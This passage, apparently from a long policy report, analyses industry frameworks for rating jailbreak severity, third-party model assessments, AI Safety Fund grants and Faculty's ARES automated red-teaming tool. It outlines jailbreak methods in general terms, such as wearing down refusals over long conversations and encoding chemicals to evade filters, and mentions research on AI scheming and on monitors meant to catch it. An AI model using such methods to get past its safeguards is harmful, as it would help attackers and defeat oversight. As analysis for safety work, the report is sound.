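Adding the scores would give some absurd results. The harm that a jailbreak adds is very roughly the extra ability it gives each attacker, multiplied by the number of attackers who use it. If the extra ability is zero, so is the product, even if a million people know the technique. In a sum, a zero on one dimension takes only three points off the maximum total, and high scores on the other dimensions can make up for it.

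The Forum makes capability gain a ceiling on the rating, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new gets the lowest rating however easy it is to find. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain is also a floor, which presumably means that a jailbreak with a very high gain can't fall below a certain rating just because it is hard to use.

The Forum says a firm should handle a jailbreak that scores 0 through its ordinary policies and the usual ratings for software flaws. It stresses that such a jailbreak isn't necessarily harmless.

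### How Anthropic's draft compares

Anthropic's four axes are nearly the same as the Forum's: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The assessor adds the scores to get a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so it makes sense to add points, which works like multiplying risks. If each point meant a threefold increase, two points would mean a ninefold one. But such a scale can't represent a risk of exactly zero, because repeatedly dividing by three never reaches zero. Anthropic therefore needs its separate rule for jailbreaks that provide no gain.

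Anthropic explains some of its scoring in more detail than the public accounts of the Forum's framework do. It separates skill in hacking, which is relevant to capability gain, from skill in using language models, which is relevant to ease of weaponization. A jailbreak that saves an expert hacker weeks of work but succeeds only for someone very good at prompting would score high for gain and low for weaponization. Anthropic lowers the score for gain if many of the model's answers are wrong and an expert has to pick out the good ones, because the attacker still has to supply the judgment.

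Anthropic gives its top score for gain, 4, to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses them. Under its rubric, Anthropic considers whether a jailbreak helps experts "and not only novices". This differs slightly from most members' cyber thresholds, which focus on models that let unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks. A jailbreak that turned thousands of beginners into mediocre hackers could matter a great deal under those thresholds without scoring a 4.

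The drafts also seem to treat secrecy differently. Anthropic gives a technique a 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, whereas the Forum's lowest score depends on the money, access or equipment needed to find the technique. A technique that a researcher found in an afternoon and reported privately could get a 0 from Anthropic and a higher score from the Forum.

Anthropic also lets assessors raise the final level if they think the sum understates the danger, but never lower it. They might raise it because nobody can fix the problem soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others. This makes it harder for a firm to understate an embarrassing result, although it could still argue for a 0 on capability gain.

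Anthropic already uses its scale to rate jailbreaks that security researchers submit to its program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws to companies, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal. OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT did not yet accept jailbreaks, according to the same post.

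Other scales leave out capability gain. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty program for AI, scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10 using a weighted sum of four fractions: the share of vendors affected (with a weight of 25%), the share of models affected (15%), the share of subjects the technique works on (30%) and the average quality of the answers (30%). In its worked example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces answers with a quality of 80%. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95.

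Assessors can count most of these things, so they should usually agree. But 0DIN's score could be high for a jailbreak that produced only information people could find with a web search. The Forum and Anthropic measure something more important but harder to assess.

### Two invented findings

Suppose someone posts a technique online that gets a model to carry out denial-of-service attacks and write simple malware. Beginners can use it on the first try. Criminals can already buy both cheaply, and models with weaker safeguards will do the same work.

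Now suppose a security researcher spends two months with privileged access to a different model. Her technique gets the model to find a critical, previously unknown flaw in a program that runs on millions of servers. The model performs as well as it would without safeguards, but only on that one program and only while she steers it. She tells only the developer.

| | Public technique | Researcher's technique |
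|---|---|---|
| Forum: capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Forum: capability scope | 3 | 0 |
| Forum: ease of deployment | 3 | 0 |
| Forum: ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Simple total | 9 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Forum: effect of capability gain | Keeps the rating at the bottom | Probably raises the rating |
| Anthropic: capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Anthropic: other axes | Not scored | At or near 0 |
| Anthropic: result | CJS-0 | Higher than CJS-0, and probably raised further |

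The simple totals put the findings in the wrong order, giving the public technique three times as many points although only the researcher's could cause a disaster. Both scales correct this. The Forum's gives capability gain a special role. Anthropic's relies on the assessor's judgment, and lists a novel, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software as one reason to raise the level.

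Neither result is permanent. If the researcher's technique leaked, its score for ease of discovery would rise to 3. If the program's makers then announced the flaw and every scanner could detect it, the technique would no longer give attackers anything new.

The public technique involves denial of service and malware, both on Anthropic's list of prohibited uses, which Fable 5's classifiers should always block. A jailbreak can therefore defeat the strictest part of a safeguard and still be rated CJS-0. This rating is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but a firm that reported only its serious jailbreaks would omit such failures.

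### A baseline that moves

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it that month, when no other tool could, would have rated highly. A jailbreak that led to the same discovery today would rate CJS-0, because scanners already detect the flaw.

The Forum's baseline also changes over time, so a technique that scores 3 for capability gain in 2026 might score 0 in 2028. A changing baseline works for a firm deciding what to fix this week, but it is much less useful for judging whether safeguards are improving. A drop from ten critical jailbreaks one year to two the next could result from better safeguards or from other companies releasing more capable models.

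The severity rating of a jailbreak also depends on how careful a firm's competitors are. If one company releases a model that readily helps hackers, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model adds less and scores lower. Attackers then have more help than before, but no single jailbreak gets a higher rating. Anthropic similarly tries to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, so it has reason to block less as those models improve.

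The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) already called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry. The rating framework is one such practice. The Forum says firms should still use ordinary means to handle jailbreaks whose rating drops to 0, and it promises to update the scale as techniques change.

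Comparing jailbreaks with currently available tools seems reasonable when the ratings are used to set priorities. A fixed baseline would be worse, since assessors who compared every jailbreak with the tools of 2021 would soon rate nearly all of them as critical. But each rating should include its date and a list of the tools the assessor compared the model with. Otherwise, someone who reads in 2028 that a jailbreak was rated "low" in 2026 won't know what the comparison was.

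### Who decides what attackers could do anyway

A developer scoring a jailbreak of its own model has two advantages that outside researchers usually lack. It can run the model without safeguards, which an assessor needs to do to tell whether a jailbreak deserves a 3 for capability gain. It also has records of how people have tried to misuse the model.

But a high score would also hurt the developer most. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's examples of a CJS-4 jailbreak, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks. The invented public technique above differs mainly in its capability gain. A single judgment about the alternatives could therefore move a jailbreak from the top of the scale to the bottom.

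Competitors might also be inclined to overrate a problem in someone else's product, and Amazon, whose researchers allegedly found the Fable 5 jailbreak, develops its own models. It is safer to rely on evidence that others can check. Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same work meets this standard fairly well, because Anthropic named the models and anyone with the technique could try it on them. An unsupported assertion that criminals could buy the same thing elsewhere would be much harder to check.

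An outsider can sometimes measure how easy a jailbreak is to discover, which a developer would otherwise have to estimate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, reports how many dollars it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four models.

A Resilient Cyber essay argues that a severity scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem, just as a scoring system for software flaws would if software makers maintained it. The essay suggests combining the work with that of an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of software risks, which is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8. The essay's author is a founding member of that project and says so. The founders also include representatives of Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business,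 so these firms would still have a voice, alongside government agencies, banks and universities.

The Frontier Model Forum only partly addresses the concern that firms may underrate jailbreaks of their own models. It invites comments from outside experts, which it will review "in consultation with our members", and it argues that a shared method will make ratings more consistent. Consistency would help if some firms were stricter than others, but not if they all tended to underrate jailbreaks of their own models.

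### What the model is connected to

The Forum's four dimensions describe a technique without accounting for where someone uses it. Resilient Cyber makes this criticism of Anthropic's draft, and it applies equally to the Forum's. A jailbreak gets the same rating in a customer service chatbot as in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems, though it does much less harm in the chatbot.

Software security has had the same problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10 and which Anthropic cites as a model. For years, US federal agencies set deadlines for fixing flaws largely by their CVSS scores. The scores didn't reflect whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach the affected computer. The government has since replaced the scores for this purpose with a decision method that considers more of the circumstances.

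The Forum could reasonably say that a developer can't know every system its customers build. But the essay's author expects that most organizations won't adjust the ratings themselves, because most never did so with CVSS scores. A company that runs an agent with broad access would be wise to treat even a "low" jailbreak as a possible emergency.

### Whether assessors would agree

A common scale is useful only if different people who rate the same jailbreak give it similar ratings. The Forum says it will continue testing this on a range of jailbreaks and will check whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. Its announcement includes no results.

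The simplest test is to have two teams rate the same jailbreaks separately and count how often they agree. The raw figure can mislead, because teams that rate most jailbreaks as low will often agree by luck. Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two teams each rate 60 of 100 jailbreaks low, 20 medium, 10 high and 10 critical, and they give the same rating to 70. They would agree on about 42 by chance alone (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42). Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.42) / 0.58, or about 0.48, so the teams got less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

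A high overall agreement figure could hide disagreement about capability gain, which matters most. If two assessors give 2 and 3 for ease of discovery, the final rating may not change, but if they give 0 and 1 for capability gain, one has put the jailbreak at the bottom of the scale and the other hasn't. The Forum should therefore publish the agreement on capability gain separately. Some assessors should also come from outside the member firms, because colleagues who share the same assumptions about criminals might agree with one another and all be wrong.

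Checking whether the ratings match real risk will be harder. Security researchers tested CVSS by checking which flaws attackers went on to exploit. According to Resilient Cyber, one study found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. To do the same for jailbreaks, the Forum would need to know which ones criminals used and what they achieved with them. Much of that evidence is probably in the member firms' records of misuse, and the Forum hasn't said whether it will ask for them.

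## Outside testers and the AI Safety Fund

A firm that rates a jailbreak of its own model, or decides whether the model has reached a threshold, is judging its own product. Outsiders can check that judgment by assessing a model with the firm's cooperation or by independently studying models that anyone can use. The Forum has written guidance on outside assessments, and its AI Safety Fund pays for outside research.

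The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes approaches that member firms use or have considered, "rather than prescribed standards", which the Forum says don't exist yet. It doesn't cover wider audits of AI companies or checks on whether they obey the law. The Forum thinks outside assessments can add to a firm's internal testing but can't replace it, because the firm's own staff know the model best.

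### What each type of assessment can show

The Forum divides outside assessments into three groups by what the developer wants from them. An assessor can confirm the developer's own work, test the model by different methods (which the Forum calls robustness), or supply skills the developer lacks (supplementation).

The discussion of capability assessments uses an invented model, Model B, as an example. Model B's release version answered 33 of 100 biology questions correctly, a low-refusal version with better tools answered 54, and virologists averaged 52.

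| Group | Type | What an outsider would do with Model B | What the outsider could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Replication testing | Run the 100 questions again and compare the scores | The questions may measure the wrong thing |
| Confirmation | Methodology review | Ask whether the questions capture what stops beginners | Mistakes the firm made while running the test |
| Confirmation | Holistic review | Check whether the results justify the firm's decision on release | Faults that appear only when someone uses the model |
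| Robustness | Open-ended assessment | Test Model B with the outsider's own tasks | Whatever those tasks don't cover |
| Robustness | Adversarial testing | Try to get past the safeguards | Attacks that the testers don't think of |
| Supplementation | Expert help | Write the questions, or play the beginners | Errors in the firm's conclusions, which are not the expert's job |

Assessors rarely repeat all of a firm's tests. They more often repeat those with surprising results or results close to a threshold, such as Model B's 54 against the virologists' 52. According to the Forum, replication often reveals errors in the original test, bias in the scoring, or a model whose answers change with small changes in wording. But a model's answers also vary by chance, so Model B could score 51 in an outsider's test, just below the experts, without anyone having made a mistake.

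A methodology review takes fewer resources because the reviewer analyzes the test's design without running the test. For example, a reviewer might ask whether a capture-the-flag exercise measures hacking or only puzzle-solving. The Forum says these reviews are most useful early, while the firm can still change the test.

In a holistic review, the assessor follows the firm's argument from the test results to its conclusion about safety. The Forum gives a useful list of errors to look for. A firm might treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, ignore unfavorable results, or assume that attackers won't try simple tricks. But the assessor sees documents describing how the safeguards should work, and the safeguards may work differently in practice.

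Open-ended assessment gives outsiders the most freedom because they choose the methods. The Forum's examples are METR, which has its own tasks for measuring whether a model can do AI research, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers. A conclusion is more credible when several assessors reach it by different methods.

The Forum's earlier documents used the term "red teaming" for adversarial testing. Testers might wear down a model's refusals over a long conversation, or describe a chemical in a notation that a filter doesn't recognize. The Forum says that training a model to refuse often changes it only superficially, so the harmful capability remains accessible. It also warns that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release, when many more are looking for them.

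In supplementation, by contrast, the outsider works for the firm's internal team and doesn't check its claims. The firm could truthfully say it had used third-party assessors if a biologist had written ten questions for Model B's benchmark, even if no outsider had examined its conclusions.

### Choosing assessors and giving them access

The developer chooses the assessor and decides when to bring one in and how deep the assessment goes. The Forum suggests that confirming a few results may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while a model near or past one might benefit from open-ended or adversarial testing as well. It doesn't say that any model must have an outside assessment.

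The Forum's criteria for a good assessor are mostly about skill. Assessors need to understand the danger in question, know how to bring out what a model can do, and show that they can protect secrets before the firm shares any. The Forum says few organizations meet these conditions. This shortage is a problem in itself, and it also means that a handful of assessors will work for the same firms repeatedly.

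The Forum pays less attention to independence. It says assessors should have independent judgment, and those who repeat a firm's tests should be independent of the people who built the model. But it also says a firm's own employees can take part in an open-ended assessment if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams responsible for testing and safeguards. Such a review could be useful, but calling it third-party would be misleading.

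The Forum advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting intellectual property such as the training data. Assessors who repeat a firm's tests may need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum admits are often hard to provide. Those who run their own tests may need only a representative version of the model and existing documents. The Forum says a version with less safety training "may potentially be helpful".

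That wording is much weaker than the Forum's advice to firms about their own capability tests, which suggested making a low-refusal version. The difference could change the result. Even a fully independent assessor who had only Model B's release version would probably get a score near 33 and wrongly report that the model was well below expert level. The firm's own staff, with the low-refusal version and better tools, would know that it could reach 54.

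An assessor's copy of a model without safeguards could leak or be misused, so there is a security reason for caution. But the Forum already asks assessors to prove that they can handle sensitive access, and a firm could let them use the low-refusal version on its own servers so that the model itself never left the company.

### Confidentiality, conflicts and publication

The Forum wants assessors to sign and keep confidentiality agreements and follow strict rules on handling data. It also wants them to document their methods, report their results comprehensively and be open about uncertainty. It doesn't say whether they should report to the public or only to the firm.

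An assessor might conclude that a firm's evidence didn't support its decision to release a model. The Forum's guidance doesn't say whether the firm may forbid the assessor to publish this conclusion, or whether the firm must mention the disagreement in its own report. A firm that followed the guidance completely could hire five assessors and publish only the findings of the most favorable one.

The Forum also says almost nothing about conflicts of interest. It doesn't suggest that assessors disclose who pays them, what other work they do for the firm, or whether they hope for more of it. It lists "sustainable funding models" for assessors as a subject for future work, along with ways of sharing findings without revealing commercial secrets. It also promised a follow-up matching its three groups to the terms used in established testing standards, but its only later technical report, on cyber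 risks, doesn't do this.

These gaps matter more than the differences among the six types of assessment. Even a rigorous replication adds nothing to public knowledge if it is never published, whereas publishing the results of a modest test at least lets others look for mistakes.

### How the AI Safety Fund began

The AI Safety Fund instead gives grants to outside researchers who aren't working on a firm's release. The four founding firms announced it in October 2023, along with Meserole's appointment. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), which reproduces the joint statement, puts the initial funding at over $10 million. The money came from the four firms, Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The Packard Foundation also intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed any money.

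The announcement didn't say how much each donor gave, so readers couldn't tell what share of the research the philanthropists were funding. Two of the philanthropists had ties to the firms. Schmidt used to run Google, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

The founders wanted the fund to focus on new model evaluations and red-teaming techniques, particularly for dangerous capabilities. They also presented it as a way to keep a pledge they had made at the White House earlier in 2023 to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems.

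The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, was to run the fund through its Meridian Prime arm. The fund's advisory committee would include independent experts, experienced grantmakers, and experts from AI companies, so the companies would have a voice in the fund's work, though not necessarily a decisive one. Meridian described its relationship with the Forum as a partnership and said in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) that it would draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies.

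### The first round

The founders said a call for proposals would follow within a few months, but when the first round began in April 2024, the fund invited particular researchers to apply. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, these "solicited grantees" would work on new ways of evaluating models, including red teaming and benchmarks. The first open call came in November 2024, 13 months after the launch.

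The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in this round, an average of about $333,000 each. According to the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, the recipients worked on biosafety evaluations, ways of addressing dangerous capabilities, and ways of identifying deceptive behavior by AI. The fund had promised to publish the recipients' names on its website in July 2024 and to make the results of the research public. The annual report describes only two of the 12 projects, the Virology Capabilities Test and a benchmark on bacterial weapons.

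The fund would pay only for research on "deployed versions" of general-purpose models. Grantees therefore can't use the money to find out whether an unreleased model is dangerous, which is the purpose of a capability assessment. They also usually test models with the safeguards on, so a low score could reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of capability.

But researchers who study a public product don't need the developer's permission, so a firm can't stop an inconvenient project by refusing access, as it can under the August 2025 guidance. In principle, the grantees have less access than an invited assessor but more freedom.

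### The second round

In November and December 2024, the fund issued three calls for proposals. Each project could last no more than a year.

| Call | Deadline | Largest grant | Subjects the fund suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | January 20, 2025 | $600,000 | Whether models help people hide weapons work, obtain pathogens or use biological design software; removing dangerous knowledge from models; making open models resist tampering |
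| Cybersecurity | January 20, 2025 | $600,000 | Whether models can find and exploit new flaws; uplift studies; phishing and other tricks on people; forecasts of AI's effect on attacks |
| AI agents and synthetic content | January 31, 2025 | $500,000 | Checking an agent's identity; overseeing agents; unexpected behavior; watermarks and other ways of authenticating media |

Red teaming was half of the fund's stated focus in 2023 but was less prominent by 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP: Biosecurity AI Research* (2024), a request for proposals, mentions it only for testing whether models can help hide the creation of a biological threat. The fund's *RFP: Cybersecurity AI Research* (2024) asks for benchmarks and uplift studies but not red teaming.

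The biosecurity call also shows how hard realistic red teaming can be. One danger it lists is that a model could deal with a contract laboratory on someone's behalf and so avoid the usual checks. The most convincing test would let a model try this with a real laboratory. But under the fund's ethics criterion, applicants must not mislead outside laboratories without their informed consent, and a laboratory that had agreed to the test might check requests more carefully than usual.

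Evaluators also judged proposals on their likely practical effect, feasibility, relevance to frontier models, plans for outside review, the team's record, diversity and openness. Applicants were supposed to make their work public under an open-source license unless they could justify restricting access, for example because the work might help someone do harm. This is a clearer commitment to publication than anything in the guidance on third-party assessments.

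The fund's limits on time and money ruled out some of the most informative work. The novice laboratory trial, for example, cost $1.9 million and took more than a year, so the fund could not have paid for it. The Forum supported that trial separately.

More than 100 teams applied, and 11 received a total of more than $5.2 million, or about $473,000 each on average. The Forum made the awards in November 2025, about ten months after the deadlines, and published the list in December. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives only the names and titles, and the titles indicate these subjects:

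| Grantee | Project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without looking inside the model |
| California Institute of Technology | An AI tool called BioSentinel for detecting biological threats that involve protein mimicry |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Overseeing large networks of AI agents without a central controller |
| Faculty AI | Automating red teaming for biological risks |
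| FAR.AI | Measuring how far language models' safety falls short of what attackers can do |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Morgan State University | How well people do cybersecurity work with AI tools and without them |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark for "ICS" and an uplift study |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might lead to harm on a large scale |
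| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks from AI agents that can operate a computer |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions can regulate groups of AI agents |

Most of the projects are evaluations. ICS probably stands for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. None of the titles is about synthetic content, although the Forum's annual report lists it as one of the round's subjects.

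Only Faculty's title mentions red teaming. FAR.AI's project probably involves it too, because measuring the gap between safeguards and attackers requires attacking the safeguards, as FAR.AI did for its security leaderboard.

### What Faculty built

Faculty, a British AI company, has published the most informative results on red teaming from the second round. In *Beyond manual red teaming*, Clarke (2026), who leads AI safety and security at Faculty, describes ARES, a system Faculty developed with SecureBio. Clarke begins with the weaknesses of human red teaming. Experts sometimes have as little as 10 hours to explore a whole area of misuse. Two experts who start with the same question may end up testing very different things, which makes it hard to compare models or versions of one model.

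ARES automates the parts of the work that take the most time:

1. A person gives it a topic within biosecurity.
2. One component writes many different opening questions.
3. Another plays the red teamer and holds a conversation of several turns with the target model.
4. A rater scores each conversation on whether the model was willing to help and how accurate, detailed and actionable its answers were, among other criteria.
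5. The system uses the questions that led to the riskiest conversations to write the next batch.

A human expert can then read the highest-scoring conversations and take over any of them at any point. The method resembles DeepMind's red model from 2022, which also learned from earlier questions that had worked. The main differences are that ARES holds longer conversations and leaves the final judgment to an expert.

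Faculty tested ARES with seven biologists from SecureBio. The biologists attacked two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, using ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another. Faculty varied the order so that practice wouldn't favor either method.

With the chat window, the biologists had a median of five conversations per session, though some ran to 50 messages. They generated hundreds with ARES, which produced 40 conversations per run. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all the increases were statistically significant. The clearest increase for both models was in willingness, meaning how readily the model complied with a harmful request.

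Some of this increase would happen even if ARES's questions were no better than a person's. Suppose a model complies in 5% of harmful conversations. A tester has about a 23% chance of seeing it comply at least once in 5 conversations (1 − 0.95⁵) and about an 87% chance in 40 (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), though the model is equally dangerous in both cases. Running more conversations makes ARES useful for finding problems, but a firm shouldn't compare its risk scores with those from manual sessions. Clarke makes a similar point and says that Faculty still has to check whether higher scores reflect real risk or the way the test works.

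Clarke acknowledges other limits too. The group had only seven people, who had mixed confidence in the automatic scores. They found working by hand better for creative lines of questioning and fine judgments. Faculty doesn't yet know whether feeding successful questions back into the system improves later ones. The biologists also came from the organization that helped develop ARES, so they weren't neutral.

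The largest gap is that neither model came from a member firm. Both are Chinese models that anyone can download, and Clarke lists "strongly safeguarded models" as something Faculty still needs to try. The fund has paid for a promising tool, but Faculty's published results don't show how well the safeguards of the fund's corporate donors hold up. The fund's rules would have allowed Faculty to test models like Claude and GPT, since they were on public sale. Faculty may have chosen downloadable models because testers can run them without worrying that the developer will block their accounts.

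### The biology grants

In June 2025, the Forum published *Latest from the FMF*, an account of its grants in biology. It covers three projects, two of them from the AI Safety Fund's first round.

The Virology Capabilities Test is the fund's best-known product, and SecureBio makes it available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. A leading model outscored most expert virologists on the test, which weakened the argument that such models were harmless. The founders had set up the fund to produce this kind of result.

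Nemesys Insights built the bacterial benchmark, which has about 1,000 prompts arranged by the steps of a biological attack. A developer could use it to find the steps where a model helps most and strengthen its safeguards there. In June 2025, the Forum said that the data and papers would be published after a review of whether they could help attackers. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues published a first paper on the framework that December. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) is among the papers that cite it.

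Outside reviewers have been fairly positive. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), which proposes a rival way of testing AI systems that do biology, credits the framework with moving from factual questions toward realistic threats. It objects that the framework looks at tasks separately, has no explicit scale for how serious a model's help becomes, and doesn't follow misuse from start to finish. The critics have a competing product, but the lack of a severity scale would matter to a firm deciding whether it had crossed a threshold.

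SecureBio's second grant is for testing AI agents, which carry out steps themselves. SecureBio staff worked on *ABC-Bench* (2026), an agent benchmark with a similar aim, but it isn't clear that the fund paid for it. One of the benchmark's design principles is to choose tasks that match the steps of an attack, so that testers can estimate a model's chances of completing all of them.

The third project the Forum described was the novice laboratory trial. The Forum said an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. If this was the board on which Meserole sat, it was not independent of the Forum.

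### How much money this is

The two rounds total about $9.2 million over roughly two years. The Forum now describes the fund as a $12 million initiative. Split equally among the four founding firms, that would be $3 million each, but they paid less because philanthropic donors also contributed.

The AI Safety Fund's grants to all 23 recipients total less than a tenth of the reported cost of training GPT-4, which finished training in 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the training had cost more than $100 million. The LAB-Bench benchmark alone cost nearly a third as much as all the grants together.

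The fund is also small compared with other funding for similar work. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, expects to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in a single year, according to its *Request for Proposals*, though only part of that will concern AI. The British government's AI Security Institute has raised £27 million for its Alignment Project, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about three times the size of the fund, but the project is about making AI systems do what people intend, so it overlaps with the fund only in part.

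Member firms also pay outside groups directly. OpenAI gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) a grant for an international system to flag biosecurity threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*. NTI's working group on evaluations, which is trying to improve on the Forum's taxonomy, therefore belongs to an organization that a member firm has funded. This doesn't discredit the working group, but it shows how hard it is to find expert organizations in this field without financial ties to member firms.

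### When the tested pay the testers

The sums are trivial for the donors but can be large for a grantee. A small research group that receives $473,000 may need the next grant to pay several salaries. Even without being asked, it might choose a safer subject, describe a bad result more gently, or test a model from a company that isn't a donor.

Several features of the fund made this less likely. Meridian ran it, philanthropists provided part of the money, and applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. All three calls for proposals stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not stop anyone from getting a grant. Because the firms' money went into a single pool, a grantee who embarrassed one firm did not lose its only source of funding. This is a better arrangement than a firm's contract with an assessor it has chosen, for which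 the Forum recommends none of these protections.

The record so far gives some support to this defense. SecureBio published a benchmark that made leading models look dangerous. The Forum funded Apollo Research and FAR.AI, which specialize in finding faults in AI models.

Nemesys also works directly for a member firm. Amazon hired it to examine the biological risks of the model Nova Premier, and published the results in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). Nemesys put 120 biology questions to the model, and three experts scored each answer without knowing its source. Nova Premier refused 17% of the questions, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the other 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions the model definitely should not answer.

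Amazon reports this as a failure rate of 61%, presumably because about 72 of the questions had that mark. Nemesys, which Amazon had paid to test the model, concluded that the model regularly showed an ability that was necessary, though not sufficient, for crossing Amazon's critical threshold for biological weapons. Amazon published this unfavorable finding.

One case can't settle the matter, since nobody outside the firms knows how many unfavorable reports they kept private. Companies may also mind some kinds of bad news more than others. A finding that a model knows more virology than most virologists is alarming, but it also shows that the model is very capable. Amazon deserves more credit for publishing that the safeguards failed on most of the worst questions, because that finding is purely embarrassing.

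The money probably influences which questions researchers study more than what they conclude. All three calls were for technical research on models. The fund didn't invite anyone to study whether member firms keep their safety promises, whether their thresholds are too high, or whether commercial pressure affects their release decisions. Researchers who are free to criticize the donors could still find no grant for the most awkward subjects.

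The small number of qualified groups is another concern. SecureBio and Nemesys received grants in both rounds. Amazon says in *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) that Nemesys works for "a variety of technology companies". Clarke's work at Faculty includes evaluations for leading AI developers. The Forum named Apollo as one of its two examples of an outside assessor in August 2025 and gave it a grant three months later. The same few organizations may therefore rely on the developers for contracts, model access and research grants at the same time.

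SecureBio also has a contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a part in another for the EU's AI Office, according to its *2025 in Review*. This public money makes it easier for SecureBio to risk displeasing a company.

### What changed in 2025

The Frontier Model Forum previously wrote on its *AI Safety Fund* page that Meridian Prime administered the fund "independently". In June 2025, the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum now says on the same page that it has managed the fund directly since that announcement.

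The fund presented the change as an advantage. According to a copy of the AI Safety Fund's old website, the Forum would bring a "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and could match research spending to new priorities in AI safety. This argument has some merit, since the developers know which tests they lack and can quickly put a good new one to use. But it was the opposite of the original argument for having Meridian.

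The fund changed managers during the second round. When researchers applied, by January 2025, the fund described itself as independent of its funders and had a separate administrator, Meridian. By the time the winners heard in November, the Forum was managing it, with an operating board drawn entirely from member firms. Four of the six firms on the board had paid into the fund, and the other two were Amazon and Meta. The Forum says the selection involved "a rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers or say whether Meridian had already made some of the choices.

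The grants don't look like favors to the industry. Apollo's and FAR.AI's projects could both turn up awkward results, and a cautious trade body could easily have chosen blander ones. The move from Meridian matters more if a grantee later wants to publish something damaging about a member firm, because the organization that might object or refuse further money now answers to that firm. Under Meridian, the firm would have had to pressure an outside organization.

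The Forum could fix part of this cheaply. It could publish the reviewers' names, say whether the conflict-of-interest policy and the advisory committee still exist, and promise in writing that grantees may publish without its approval, subject only to a check by outside experts for dangerous details. It could also hand the fund to another outside administrator, though paying one would use up part of a small budget.

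The fund has little money left. If it totals $12 million and has awarded $9.2 million, at most $2.8 million remains, before subtracting Meridian's costs. Meserole writes in the annual report that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million through its partnership with the fund, which would leave less than $2 million. The Forum doesn't explain the difference.

The Forum plans to spend the rest of the AI Safety Fund on narrow projects aimed at "urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security research. It doesn't say what the bottlenecks are or who will identify them. The page no longer invites researchers to register for future rounds, so the Forum may commission the work it wants. The remaining money could pay for four to six more projects at the average size of the second round's grants.

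## Whether member firms do what the documents describe

The Forum doesn't require its members to follow its guidance, so the way to find out whether they do is to look at how they test their models. Six practices in its field should leave traces that outsiders can look for:

- keeping the testing team separate from the people who build the model;
- making a test version of the model that refuses less;
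- comparing the model with people doing the same task;
- bringing in outside experts, and stating how many there were and what access they had;
- publishing the methods and their limits;
- containing dangerous tests, which means keeping a model under test away from real computers.

Anthropic and OpenAI released new leading models in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

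| Practice | Anthropic (Mythos 5.2) | OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
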